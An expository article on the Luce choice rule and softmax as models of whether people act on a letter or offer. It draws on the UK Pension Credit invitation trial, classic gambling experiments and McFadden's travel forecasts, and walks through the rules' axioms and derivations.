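# Luce choice and softmax as models of whether people act, and where they fail

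## Predicting whether a person will act

The Luce choice rule and softmax are closely related rules for predicting how often a person will pick each of her options. Both convert numbers representing how good the options are into probabilities. Researchers use them to model choices ranging from laboratory gambles to daily commutes. They can also be used to predict whether someone who receives a letter, warning, request or piece of advice will act on it.

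A government office writes to a woman that she can claim a weekly benefit if she fills in a form. The options that a model assumes a person is choosing among are called the choice set. Here, they are claiming and doing nothing. Doing nothing is called the inaction option, and it has a value of its own because it spares her the paperwork and leaves her income unchanged.

The modeller chooses which options to include, and they may not match the options the woman sees. She could ring an advice line, hand the letter to her son or put it in a drawer until next week. A model with two options counts all of these as doing nothing, at least until her form arrives.

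Each option has a utility, a number for how good it is for the person by whatever measure the model uses. For claiming, the measure might be only the pounds a week she would receive, or it might also include the hour spent on the form and her dislike of asking the state for money. The model uses the utilities to calculate a choice probability for each option, the chance that she picks it. The probabilities add up to one, so with two options the chance that she does nothing is one minus the chance that she claims.

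*Pension Credit ‘Invitation to Claim’ Trial* (Yates, Gifford and colleagues, 2024) reports on such a letter, which Britain's Department for Work and Pensions sent to 2,409 households in ten local authority areas in July 2023, with a reminder in September. Pension Credit tops up the incomes of poorer people over State Pension age. In the financial year ending 2022, only 63% of those entitled to it received it, and the families who did not claim went without about £2,200 a year on average. Better data later showed that only 708 of the households sent the letter had probably been entitled. Of these, 259 (36.6%) claimed within about four months, compared with 6.2% of some 45,400 similar households elsewhere that got no letter.

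The department did not pick the ten areas at random, so part of the gap may come from differences between places. That part is unlikely to be large, because even in the area with the weakest response, 25% of the households claimed, four times the rate without a letter.

### Why the prediction is a probability

Older theories of utility did not allow for chance. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) describes them as giving each option a utility and inferring the person's preferences from the order of the utilities. If claiming has the higher utility, the woman claims every time she faces the choice.

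People often choose differently when offered the same choice again. In a classic 1951 experiment, which Rieskamp and colleagues review, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people simple gambles, holding the odds fixed and varying the prize. Participants' acceptance rates rose gradually with the prize, in a smooth S-shaped curve, whereas someone with firm preferences would refuse every gamble up to a certain prize and accept every gamble above it. Curves of the same shape appear when people judge which of two sounds is louder or which of two objects is heavier.

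In a larger study, *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, the economist John Hey (2001) tested whether people choose more consistently with practice. He gave 53 people the same 100 choices between pairs of gambles in each of five sessions, and paid them according to the outcomes of the gambles they chose. Rieskamp and colleagues report that participants changed 11% of their choices on average between the first and second sessions, and 9% between the fourth and fifth. Individual rates ranged from 1% to 21%. Nobody made the same 100 choices in both of the first two sessions, and only one person did so across the last three.

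Practice therefore helped a little on average, but Hey found that the noise faded for some people and stayed high for others. The percentages may also overstate inconsistency, because participants could not declare a tie between two gambles. A person who was indifferent had to pick one, and might switch from one session to the next without any change in what she wanted.

Other experimenters have found more switching than Hey did. When they presented pairs of gambles with about the same expected value but different risks twice, people changed their minds on roughly a quarter of the pairs. That fits the S-shaped curve, since behaviour on it is least predictable when the options are nearly equally attractive. The delay between the two occasions does not seem to explain the switching. According to the publisher's description of Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025), a textbook on models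 of this kind, the share of reversals is substantial whether minutes or days separate the trials.

The gamble experiments depend on repeated choices, but a letter about a benefit usually calls for one decision. With letters, uncertainty also arises because people differ in ways the modeller cannot see, and this second source matters at least as much. In Access Magazine in 2002, the economist Daniel McFadden recalled how he arrived at this idea in the 1960s. In a population with varied tastes, self-interest leads some people to choose one option and others another, and the costs and merits of the options determine the tipping point.

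Suppose each pensioner has a fixed minimum weekly benefit, £3 for one and £40 for another, and always fills in the form if the benefit is at least that much and never if it is less. An official who doesn't know these minimums can only forecast what share of pensioners will claim at £20 a week. As the benefit rises, that share rises gradually, because each extra pound meets a few more people's minimums. The resulting curve can look just like the curve for a single gambler who wavers.

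The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for McFadden's Nobel prize, *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), distinguishes two interpretations of choice probability, one from psychology and one from economics. In the psychological tradition, an individual's choice is itself probabilistic. In McFadden's approach, the choice is deterministic, and the probability reflects what the analyst does not know about the individual and her options. The Academy adds that economists could easily accept this interpretation because they mostly want to know what fraction of a population will choose something.

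A 37% response to a single round of letters could mean that every household had a 37% chance of claiming, or that 37% of households were sure to claim and the rest were sure not to. A reminder to the households that had not claimed would bring in another 37% of them in the first case and none in the second. The Pension Credit figure combines responses to the first letter and the reminder, so it does not show which case is closer to the truth.

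The rules came out of the study of perception. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), observed that a person comparing the same two things, such as two weights or two samples of handwriting, gives different answers at different times, and he concluded that the inner response to each thing fluctuates. In 1959 another psychologist, R. Duncan Luce, instead treated the value of each option as fixed and the choice itself as random. McFadden, in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (working paper 1972, published 1974), connected this work to the economic theory of self-interested choice and gave economists a way to estimate the resulting model from data on individuals' choices.

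### The relative-utility account

Taken literally, the Luce rule and softmax both lead to a relative-utility account of action, in which the chance that a person acts depends only on how acting compares with not acting. If a person is deciding whether to make a claim, anything that makes claiming better or doing nothing worse raises the chance that she claims. If the two options are equally good, she is as likely to claim as not.

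Luce choice and softmax are appealing because a researcher can predict a response from how the two options compare and how strongly such comparisons sway people, without knowing anything else about the person or the setting. This simplicity depends on five assumptions.

- Other options do not matter: if the letter also offers a telephone appointment, the odds of filling in the form against doing nothing stay as they were.
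- The general level of value does not matter: if claiming and doing nothing both become better by the same amount (or, for the Luce rule, in the same proportion), she is as likely to claim as before.
- One noise parameter, a number for how far chance enters into her choices, fits every comparison she makes, whether easy or hard.
- Effort is simply subtracted, so that the work of filling in the form lowers the value of claiming in the way a fee would.
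- She has noticed the letter and knows what the benefit is worth to her.

A model can make assumptions like these and still forecast well. In the early 1970s, while the San Francisco area was building an electric railway called Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), McFadden set out to predict its use. His team surveyed individual travellers and estimated how travel time, cost and similar features affected their choices, using the multinomial logit model, which is what economists call softmax. The official forecast, based loosely on flows between city zones, was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%. In 1975, after BART had opened, the actual share was 6.2%.

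McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that, to some extent, "we were right for the wrong reasons." The team had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses once the railway opened. A correct total can hide such errors, but they would show up if someone used the same model for a different question, such as whether to build a car park at a station.

He came to think that many departures from simple self-interest are mistakes in perception. For instance, travellers pay more attention to a parking charge than to the wear on their cars, although both cost them money. He also thought that people learn rules of thumb that keep them from acting too much against their own interests, which would explain why forecasts that assume self-interest are often roughly right.

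The Pension Credit letter bears mainly on the last of the five assumptions, about noticing and knowing. The letter did not increase anyone's entitlement. It may have made a claim a little easier to start, but claimants still had to give details of their savings and income. The actual benefits and effort of claiming were therefore much the same whether or not a household got the letter, yet households that got it were about six times as likely to claim. If all the households without a letter had known what they were entitled to, their 6.2% claim rate would mean that most of them thought an average of about £2,200 a year was not worth the trouble of filling in the form.

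It is much more likely that they did not know. Yates and colleagues interviewed 19 recipients of the letter. All of them had heard of Pension Credit, but many had assumed they would not qualify, including some whose claims then succeeded. In an earlier survey, from 2012, of 2,224 people who were entitled to the benefit but not receiving it, 65% said this was because they thought they were not entitled or had too much money, and 92% said they would apply if they knew they were entitled. That is far above the 36.6% who claimed after the letter, but the two figures are only loosely comparable, because the letter told people only that they might be entitled, and it is easier to tell an interviewer that one would apply than to do it.

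One can keep the relative-utility account despite this by replacing the real utility of claiming with the perceived utility, which depends on what the person knows, believes and notices. This change is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to use. An official can look up what a household would receive, but she has to ask or guess what the household believes it would receive.

Among households that got no letter, those entitled to more were more likely to claim successfully, as softmax would predict. About 2% of those entitled to less than £10 a week did so, against 7% of those entitled to £100 or more. Among households that got the letter, those with small entitlements were no less likely to succeed than those with large ones. Recipients may have been responding to the news that they might get something, with little idea of how much. One of them said, "I'm not going to lose anything,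 but I might gain." Selection may also play a part, because households that have left £100 a week unclaimed for years are unusual, and whatever held them back before, whether pride, illness or unopened post, may have held them back again when the letter came.

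## The Luce rule and its relation to softmax

The Luce rule follows from a single condition on choice probabilities, which Luce called the choice axiom. Utilities do not appear in it. Write P(i, A) for the probability that a person picks option i when her choice set is A, and P(B, A) for the probability that the option she picks from A belongs to a smaller group B. For every such group, and every option i in it, the axiom requires that

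P(i, A) = P(i, B) × P(B, A).

Suppose a letter lets pensioners claim a benefit by form or by telephone, and that 30% of recipients fill in the form, 20% ring and 50% do nothing. Let B consist of the form and doing nothing, which together account for 80% of the choices. If the office closes the telephone line, the axiom implies that 0.30/0.80 = 37.5% will fill in the form and 62.5% will do nothing. The people who would have rung would split 3 to 5 between the form and doing nothing, just as everyone else does.

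Conditional probability works in the same way. Someone who learns that a die has landed on an even number rules out the odd numbers and scales up the probabilities of the even ones. Luce noticed that his axiom matched the mathematician Alfréd Rényi's general theory of conditional probability, and *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) extends the match to choice sets with infinitely many options. The match is only algebraic. Learning that a woman did not ring differs from taking away her telephone line, and only an experiment can show whether the two lead to the same probabilities.

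### From the axiom to the weights

Let X be the finite set of all options, and assume that a person picks each option with positive probability from every choice set that contains it. Let the weight v(i) be the probability of picking i from X. The Luce rule then follows in three steps.

1. Applying the axiom to X and any smaller set B gives v(i) = P(i, B) × P(B, X).
2. She picks only one option, so P(B, X) is the sum of the weights of the options in B.
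3. Dividing by that sum, which is positive, gives P(i, B) = v(i) / (sum of v(j) over all options j in B).

The converse also holds. If probabilities come from positive weights in this way, then P(i, B) is v(i) divided by the total weight of B, and P(B, A) is the total weight of B divided by the total weight of A. When we multiply the two, the total for B cancels, leaving v(i) divided by the total for A, which is P(i, A).

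The choice probabilities depend only on the ratios between the weights. Weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 for the options in the letter give the same probabilities as weights of 3, 2 and 5.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) follows from the same formula. For any two choice sets A and B that both contain i and j,

P(i, A) / P(j, A) = P(i, B) / P(j, B) = v(i) / v(j).

The odds of filling in the form rather than doing nothing are 3 to 5 with or without the telephone line. IIA and the choice axiom are equivalent when all probabilities are positive.

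The assumption of positive probabilities rules out a person who never picks some option. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) dropped this assumption in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* and showed that the axiom then allows exactly those rules in which a person chooses only among the top options in a fixed ranking, with probabilities proportional to positive weights if several tie. The deterministic preferences of older utility theory therefore also satisfy the axiom, as the case with no ties.

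The paper takes its title from Luce, who in 1977 called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Rationality here means consistency across choice sets, so a pensioner whose weights strongly favour leaving £2,200 a year unclaimed can still satisfy the axiom.

### The softmax formula

Softmax starts from utilities, which may be positive, negative or zero. If option i has utility u(i), its probability is

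P(i) = exp(βu(i)) / (sum of exp(βu(j)) over all options j in the choice set).

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and β is the sensitivity. If the only options are acting and doing nothing, dividing the top and bottom by exp(βu(act)) leaves

P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), where d = u(act) − u(nothing).

This is the logistic curve. It equals one half where the two options are equally good, rises most steeply there, and has the same S shape as the acceptance rates in Mosteller and Nogee's gambling experiment.

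The odds of acting against doing nothing are exp(βd). Franke and Degen, in *The softmax function*, a tutorial for cognitive scientists, use this to interpret β as the logarithm of the odds when one option is better by one unit. With β = 1, a one-unit advantage gives odds of 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. Doubling β squares the odds, so with β = 2 they are 7.4 to 1, or an 88% chance.

Because the curve flattens towards its ends, the same gain in utility changes the share of people who act much more in some groups than in others. In the Pension Credit trial, the odds of claiming were about 8.7 times as high with a letter as without one. The same increase in odds would raise the rate to 74% in a group where 25% already claimed, but only to 8% in a group where 1% did.

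### In what sense the Luce rule is a special case

Using exp(βu(i)) as the weight v(i) turns the Luce rule into softmax. Softmax therefore satisfies the choice axiom and IIA, whatever the utilities.

Conversely, any Luce rule can be written as a softmax by setting each option's utility to the logarithm of its weight. Since exp(log v) = v, softmax with β = 1 gives Luce's ratio, v(i) over the sum of the weights. Other values of β give the ratio with every weight raised to the power β. With weights of 3 and 1, the first option has probability 3/4 when β = 1 and 9/10 when β = 2.

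Luce's ratio is the special case of softmax in which utilities are logarithms of weights and β is 1. Even so, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that a set of choice frequencies fits one rule if and only if it fits the other, so a researcher who infers the utilities from people's choices can use either.

Choices alone cannot separate softmax's sensitivity parameter β from the scale of the utilities. Utilities of 0 and 1 with β = 2 give the same probabilities as utilities of 0 and 2 with β = 1. Many researchers use the names "Luce" and "softmax" interchangeably. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), for example, uses "Luce error" for the exponential formula with a sensitivity parameter.

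### When the utilities come from outside

The two rules give different forecasts when a researcher measures utilities independently of the choices, for instance in pounds a week or on a rating scale, and puts the same numbers into both formulas. The table gives the probability of acting when acting has a utility of 3 and doing nothing has a utility of 1, and after two changes to those numbers.

| Utilities | Plain ratio | Softmax with β = 1 |
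|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 13 and 11 (10 added to both) | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 30 and 10 (both multiplied by 10) | 0.75 | almost 1 |

If two options have utilities 3 and 1, adding 10 to both leaves the difference at 2, so softmax gives the same choice probabilities, but it brings the ratio of the utilities close to one. Multiplying both by 10 leaves the ratio at 3 to 1 but raises the difference to 20, which at β = 1 gives softmax odds of nearly 500 million to one.

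The plain ratio therefore depends on where the scale has its zero, and softmax depends on the size of the unit. A change of unit is easy to correct by rescaling β. A researcher who switches from pounds to pence divides β by 100 and gets the same forecasts.

Changing the zero point of the utility scale is harder to deal with, because it changes the probabilities that the plain ratio gives. Suppose a woman has £180 a week and could claim another £20. If utility is her weekly income, claiming is worth 200 and not claiming is worth 180, so the plain ratio gives her a 53% chance of claiming. If utility is what she gains, the options are worth 20 and 0, and she is certain to claim. Both are sensible ways to count the same money. Softmax gives the same probability for both, which is 73% if β is 0.05 per pound. When economists infer utilities from choices between gambles, the zero is arbitrary, so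 the plain ratio has no definite value.

The plain ratio also fails when utilities are negative, as they may be if filling in a form is more trouble than the benefit is worth. Utilities of 3 and −1 give "probabilities" of 1.5 and −0.5. Utilities of 2 and −2 require division by zero. Utilities of −1 and −3 give valid probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75, but the worse option gets the higher one. Adding a constant to make every utility positive removes the impossible values, but the forecast then depends on which constant the researcher adds. Softmax avoids the problem because exp(x) is positive for every x.

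IIA holds if an option's weight is any positive function of its utility. To get the exponential, we must also require that adding the same amount to every utility never changes the odds. Raising a utility by any given amount must then multiply the weight by the same factor everywhere on the scale, and exponentials are the only continuous functions that do this. If we instead require that multiplying every utility by the same positive number never changes the odds, the weights must be powers of the utilities, as in the plain ratio. Experiments must settle which requirement fits people better.

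Other theorists derive the exponential form from different premises. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, keeps the standard axioms of expected utility for events that depend on chance, imposes IIA and a monotonicity condition on the agent's own choices, and proves that only softmax satisfies them all. The result describes how an agent who meets these conditions would choose, but people may not meet them.

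*A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) derives softmax partly from the assumption that when someone faces two separate decisions at once, her choice in one is statistically independent of her choice in the other. It also notes the known result that if people each follow softmax but differ in how much they care about money or time, the group's choice frequencies do not follow softmax. A single softmax formula fitted to all pensioners could therefore forecast their choices poorly even if each of them follows softmax.

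### Softmax from random noise

The axioms restrict a person's choice probabilities without describing how she chooses. A random utility model describes the process. Each time she chooses, the model adds a random error to the utility of each option, and she picks the option with the highest total. Softmax follows if the errors are independent and all come from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). The distribution has a longer tail on the right, so large errors in an option's favour are more common than equally large errors against it. A higher β means smaller errors.

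Yellott (1977) gives a short proof in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. It treats the choice as a race between alarm clocks that ring at random times.

1. Let T be a random waiting time with an average of one, of the kind that describes radioactive decay: however long one has waited, the chance of a ring in the next moment is the same. Then −log(T)/β has exactly the Gumbel distribution above.
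2. Write v(i) for exp(βu(i)). Multiplying the noisy utility of option i by β gives βu(i) − log T(i), which equals log(v(i)/T(i)).
3. The option with the highest noisy utility is therefore the one with the smallest T(i)/v(i). That quantity is itself a random waiting time, for a clock that rings at an average rate of v(i).
4. The chance density that clock i rings at time t is v(i) × exp(−v(i)t), and the chance that another clock j is still silent is exp(−v(j)t). If V is the sum of all the weights, multiplying these together gives v(i) × exp(−Vt). Adding up over all times t gives v(i)/V.

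Softmax is the Luce rule with weights exp(βu(i)). The Luce rule also gives the probability that each of several clocks rings first, if they ring independently and at random and their constant average rates are the weights. If one clock rings three times an hour on average and another once an hour, the faster one rings first three times out of four.

The psychologists Eric Holman and Anthony Marley had found by 1965 that Gumbel noise produces Luce's rule. Yellott later showed that only the Gumbel distribution does so if people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs. If they choose only from pairs, other distributions also work, as long as the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. He gave an example with a formula at least a page long, but thought no one would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

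Thurstone had assumed normally distributed errors. These do not give Luce's rule even for choices between two options, but after suitable scaling the two models' predictions for such choices never differ by more than about one percentage point. This makes the models very hard to tell apart. Yellott describes a large set of paired comparisons, published by Dawkins in 1969, that Thurstone's model, Luce's rule and a model of Dawkins's own all fitted about equally well.

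The uniqueness result also assumes that the person picks the option with the highest noisy utility, that the noise is added to the utility, and that the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. Yellott points out that without independence, one cannot infer the distribution of the noise from choices. For example, a bad mood that lowers the appeal of every option equally doesn't change which one the person picks, so it cannot be detected from choice data.

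Finding that people's choices follow softmax does not show that their minds contain Gumbel noise, because other processes lead to the same formula. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm mention two. In one, people gather costly information before choosing, and in the other, evidence builds up over time until it reaches a threshold. In McFadden's interpretation, each person's choice may involve no noise.

Yellott gave one reason to expect Gumbel noise in particular. Suppose a person can choose a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk, and each drink is then replaced with ten identical copies. It seems reasonable that she should be as likely to end up with coffee as before. Within the class of noise models Yellott considered, only the Gumbel distribution guarantees this. The highest of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, except that it is shifted upwards by a fixed amount. The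 shift is the same for all three drinks, so the chance of choosing each one doesn't change.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the person makes an independent error about each of ten identical cups. If she judges coffee once and applies that judgement to every cup, the ten copies share one error, and her chance of choosing coffee stays the same whatever the distribution of errors, so the reasonable condition no longer implies the Gumbel.

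Direct evidence about the shape of the noise is limited. *Beyond Labels* (2026) compares a Gumbel distribution with the residuals from a linear formula that predicts people's ratings of how pleasant words are and how attractive images are. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 9.5 percentage points for words and 3 for images, with the misfit in the extreme tails. The paper tested the Gumbel against its mirror image, which fitted less well, but not against the bell curve, so it gives no reason to prefer the Gumbel to the bell curve. The residuals also reflect any mistakes in the linear formula, and errors in ratings may differ from errors in choices.

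### Softmax from maximum entropy

Softmax can also be justified without any theory of noise. Suppose a researcher knows only the utility of each option and the average utility a person obtains over many choices. Many sets of probabilities would give that average. One way to choose among them is to take the set with the highest entropy, −(sum of p(i) × log p(i)), which is the set softmax gives. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is. It is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

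To find that set, attach a multiplier β to the condition that the average utility has the known value and a multiplier λ to the condition that the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(i) is zero:

−log p(i) − 1 + βu(i) + λ = 0.

So p(i) = exp(βu(i)) × exp(λ − 1). The second factor is the same for every option, and since the probabilities sum to one, it must equal 1 / Σⱼ exp(βu(j)). This is softmax, with β set to the value that gives the known average.

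Franke and Degen give an example in which three options have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the expected utility is 0.75. Choice probabilities of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.65 give that expected utility, with an entropy of 0.887. Softmax with β = 1.67 gives the same expected utility, with probabilities of about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. Its entropy is 0.901, the highest possible for that expected utility.

This derivation is about what a researcher should assume when she knows very little, and it doesn't show how people make choices. It also starts from an odd state of knowledge, since a researcher who has watched someone choose often enough to know their average utility will usually know how often they picked each option. Franke and Degen add that the derivation requires accepting entropy as the right measure of neutrality.

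They also describe a version in which the person has a reason to vary her choices. In a changing world, someone who always picks the same option will not notice when another becomes better. She can stay informed about all of them by choosing as unpredictably as possible while keeping her average utility acceptable. This is plausible for someone choosing where to have lunch every day, but much less so for a pensioner who receives one letter about one benefit.

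When the only choice is whether to act, the average utility determines the probability of acting, without any need to maximize entropy. If acting has a utility of 1, doing nothing has a utility of 0 and the average is 0.366, then the probability of acting must be 36.6%, because no other probability gives that average.

### Testing the rule with incomplete data

The choice axiom does not restrict the probability of acting in that situation either. Any probability between zero and one fits the Luce rule, because some pair of weights always produces it. A researcher can test the rule only by comparing several choice sets.

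Luce's original theorem assumes data on every possible choice set, and a later version, by Luce and Patrick Suppes, assumes data on every pair. Few studies have either. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm found the condition that applies to any collection of choice sets, including data in which nobody picks some of the options. It concerns loops of options in which each neighbouring pair appears together in some choice set, and people sometimes pick each of the two from that set. The odds of each option against the next, multiplied together all the way round the loop, must equal one. This holds under the Luce rule because each odds is a ratio of two weights, and the weights cancel. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm also proved that if the product is one for every such loop in the data, then weights exist that fit all the data exactly.

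One option gets a weight of one, and the weight of any other option is the product of the odds along a chain that connects the two. The condition on loops ensures that different chains give the same weight. If no chain connects two groups of options, the data don't show how the weights in the two groups compare.

Suppose an office sends one group a letter offering a claim by form and another group a letter offering a claim by telephone, and that 40% and 25% respond. It also surveys a third group on whether they would rather claim by form, by telephone or through a home visit. No pair of options appears in more than one of these choice sets, so a researcher cannot check IIA by comparing the same odds in two places. The researcher can still check the odds around a loop, from doing nothing to the telephone to the form and back, because the Luce rule requires their product to be one. The odds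 of doing nothing against telephoning are 3 to 1, and the odds of filling in the form against doing nothing are 2 to 3. The people surveyed must therefore choose the telephone exactly half as often as the form. Otherwise, no set of weights can fit the data.

Without the survey, the office could not test the Luce rule. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm call a study that pairs one reference option with each of the others a star design. Such a study contains no loops that could violate the condition, so the Luce rule fits it perfectly whatever people do. They report that star designs are common in economics and psychology. A series of letters that each ask for one action, with doing nothing as the only alternative, is also a star design, so the office would never find evidence against the rule however many letters it sent.

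If utilities are measured independently, the response to even a single letter can test softmax. If the utility of claiming is the money a household would gain and the utility of doing nothing is zero, claiming is the better option for every entitled household. Softmax then predicts that at least half of them will claim, for any non-negative β. In the Pension Credit trial, 36.6% claimed, so a researcher who wants to keep softmax needs a different measure of utility.

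## Treating inaction as an option

With acting and doing nothing as the only two options, softmax becomes the logistic formula:

P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(act) − u(inaction)))).

If rising fuel prices make it harder for the woman with the benefit letter to live on her present income, u(inaction) falls, and the model predicts that she is more likely to claim, as it would if the benefit rose.

### Setting the utility of inaction to zero

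Softmax depends only on the difference between the utilities of acting and not acting, so choices cannot reveal both utilities, and researchers fix one by convention. They usually set the utility of inaction to zero because inaction is available in every choice of this kind. An action's utility then measures how much better it is than doing nothing. Researchers face the same problem when they infer what people value from their choices between AI systems' answers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that many sets of values generally fit such choices equally well, and that the best fit becomes unique once the value of one reference action is known.

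Doing nothing can leave people worse off even when its utility is set to zero. When fuel prices rise, the convention keeps the utility of inaction at zero, so the change appears as a rise in the utility of claiming. A researcher who compares fitted utilities from two winters could wrongly attribute the rise to people liking the benefit more rather than needing it more.

In economists' models of demand, the equivalent of inaction is the outside option, which usually means buying none of the products on offer. Without it, softmax can predict only how buyers divide among the products. If utility falls by the same amount for every extra pound, and every seller raises prices by £5, the predicted shares stay the same and nobody stops buying. When the model includes an outside option with utility fixed at zero, the same price rise reduces every product's share and some customers stop buying.

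In practice, researchers rarely know the whole utility of acting. They measure a few features, such as price, estimate how much each one matters, and add a constant for everything else. For example, Annaswamy and Nair (2022), in *Human Behavioral Models Using Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, surveyed 955 people in greater Boston about three ways to travel: public transport, a shared ride with strangers, and a private ride-hailing car such as an UberX. In their model, the utility of a trip depends on its price, on the minutes spent walking, waiting and riding, and on a constant. They set the constant for public transport to zero and estimated the other two as −2.2 for the shared ride and −2.6 for the private car.

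If the constant were the only difference between a shared ride and public transport, a traveller with the average value of −2.2 would choose the shared ride 10% of the time. Each extra dollar on the fare lowers utility by about 0.05 on average, so the constant has the same effect as a $43 surcharge on each trip. Few people can dislike sharing a car that much, so the constant probably also includes habit, the bother of booking, and uncertainty about when the car will come. The estimate is precise, with a standard error of 0.15, but it does not separate these causes.

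The constant also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 1.8. On the same terms, a person whose constant was one standard deviation above the average would choose the shared ride 40% of the time, and a person one standard deviation below would choose it less than 2% of the time.

Public transport is the baseline in this model, but choosing it isn't inaction, because everyone in the model makes the trip. The same chapter describes a choice closer to accepting or declining an offer, in which drivers either enter a tolled stretch of road or stay on a free one. Engineers put the two-option formula into a system that adjusts the toll as traffic builds up. Using data from a highway in Minneapolis, they showed that the model-based toll controlled congestion much more efficiently. This tests whether the formula is good enough for setting tolls, but it is a weaker test of whether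 the formula describes drivers accurately, because a system that keeps correcting the toll can make up for some errors in predicting how they respond.

### Indifference and the 50% prediction

When acting and doing nothing are equally good, softmax predicts that people act half the time. In a random utility model, this is because both options receive errors from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the higher utility once the errors are added.

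The prediction that an indifferent person will act half the time looks wrong for many real decisions. A person who finds filling in a form and leaving it equally good will normally leave it, since that is what happens if she never decides. A defender of the model can reply that her reluctance to get started makes acting less attractive, so she was never indifferent. But if the researcher counts people as indifferent only when they act half the time, the 50% prediction is true by definition. Testing it requires some other way to tell when the options are equally good.

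Mosteller and Nogee (1951) adopted that definition openly in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*. To measure how much people valued different sums of money, they needed gambles that a person found exactly as good as not gambling. Indifference is hard to see in someone's behaviour because people either accept a gamble or refuse it. Mosteller and Nogee therefore offered each gamble many times and called a person indifferent if he accepted it half the time. *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Moscati's history of the experiment, traces the idea to Thurstone's work on comparing sensations.

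The experiment ran at Harvard from February to May 1949, with ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Each man received a dollar at the start of a session. The experimenters showed him a "hand" of five dice, such as 66431, ranked as in poker, and named a prize. If he accepted, he rolled five dice, winning the prize if he beat the hand and losing 5 cents if he didn't. If he refused, he won and lost nothing. The seven hands had odds from 2 to 1 in his favour to 101 to 1 against, and he knew the odds of each. The prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07. Mosteller and Nogee varied the prize rather than the odds because most people are more used to thinking about money than about probabilities.

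*Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2017) reproduces the graph for one participant, who was playing against the hand 55221. Roughly one roll in three beats that hand, so winning 10 cents or losing 5 is a fair bet. (The paper describes the gamble as paying 5 cents for an even chance of the prize, which also makes 10 cents fair.) His acceptance rate rose steadily with the prize and crossed one half at slightly more than 10 cents.

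For this man, the 50% prediction could be checked against an independent standard, and it was nearly right. If utility is the average gain in cents, gambling and refusing are equally good at a prize of 10 cents, which is very close to the prize at which he accepted half the time. Expected utility theory assumes that people always take the option with the higher average utility, so it cannot produce his gradual curve, whatever his utility for money.

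The gradual rise supports softmax only as one of several models with an S-shaped curve. Thurstone's bell-curve noise would fit about as well, and Mosteller and Nogee, who published eight years before Luce, did not try to choose between formulas. They used the curve to find the prize at which the man was indifferent, and from that they worked out his utility for the prize. They set the utility of no change to 0 and that of losing 5 cents to −1. If p is the chance of winning and M the prize, indifference means that

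0 = p × u(M) − (1 − p), so u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

The utility of the prize equals the odds against winning it, so a man who was indifferent at 10.5 cents with odds of 2 to 1 against had a utility of 2 for that amount.

Mosteller and Nogee then used these utilities to predict choices in a harder game with two hands to beat. They thought the predictions were in the right direction but less accurate than they had hoped. The students tended to be cautious and the guardsmen to seek risk, so a single curve for all of them would have hidden this difference.

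Setting the utility of refusal to zero also caused a problem. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), who set out to improve on the experiment, objected in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* that nearly every choice was between playing and not playing, so anyone who enjoyed playing had a reason to accept besides the prize. Suppose the fun of a roll is worth 0.1, a tenth of the pain of losing 5 cents. At odds of 2 to 1 against, a player is then indifferent between playing and refusing when the prize has a utility of 1.7, but the experimenters still record its utility as 2.

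Such feelings seem to have mattered. The men could have kept their dollar and sat out a whole session, but none ever did. One man seldom played against a particular hand, which he later said felt unlucky, although he accepted the same or smaller prizes against a hand that was harder to beat.

Davidson and colleagues mostly asked people to choose between two gambles, so any pleasure in playing applied equally to both options and cancelled out. An office that wants to know whether people will respond to its letters at all cannot use this design, so it has to include people's feelings about responding itself in the utility of acting.

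### Working back from a 2% response

Turning the formula round gives the difference in utility that corresponds to any response rate P:

β(u(act) − u(inaction)) = log(P/(1 − P)).

If 2% of people respond to a letter, the odds of responding are 1 to 49, and the natural logarithm of 1/49 is about −3.9. If inaction has a utility of zero, the utility of acting is about −3.9 when β = 1 and about −1.9 when β = 2.

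The noise sets the unit here. With β = 1, the difference between the two random errors has a standard deviation of 1.8, so −3.9 means acting is worse by a little over two standard deviations of the noise. Someone would respond only if there were an unusually large error in favour of acting.

It is tempting to conclude that the recipients would rather not have what the letter offers. The Pension Credit trial suggests how misleading that could be. For a rough calculation, take the claim rates among households that got no letter, about 2% for the smallest entitlements and 7% for the largest, and suppose that they belong to households entitled to exactly £5 and £105. Fitting a constant and a value per pound then gives

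u(claim) = −3.96 + 0.013 × (pounds a week).

The constant is as large as the utility of £300 a week. If it reflected a preference, a household would need an offer of about £300 every week before it was as likely to claim as not, which is implausibly large for a dislike of filling in a form.

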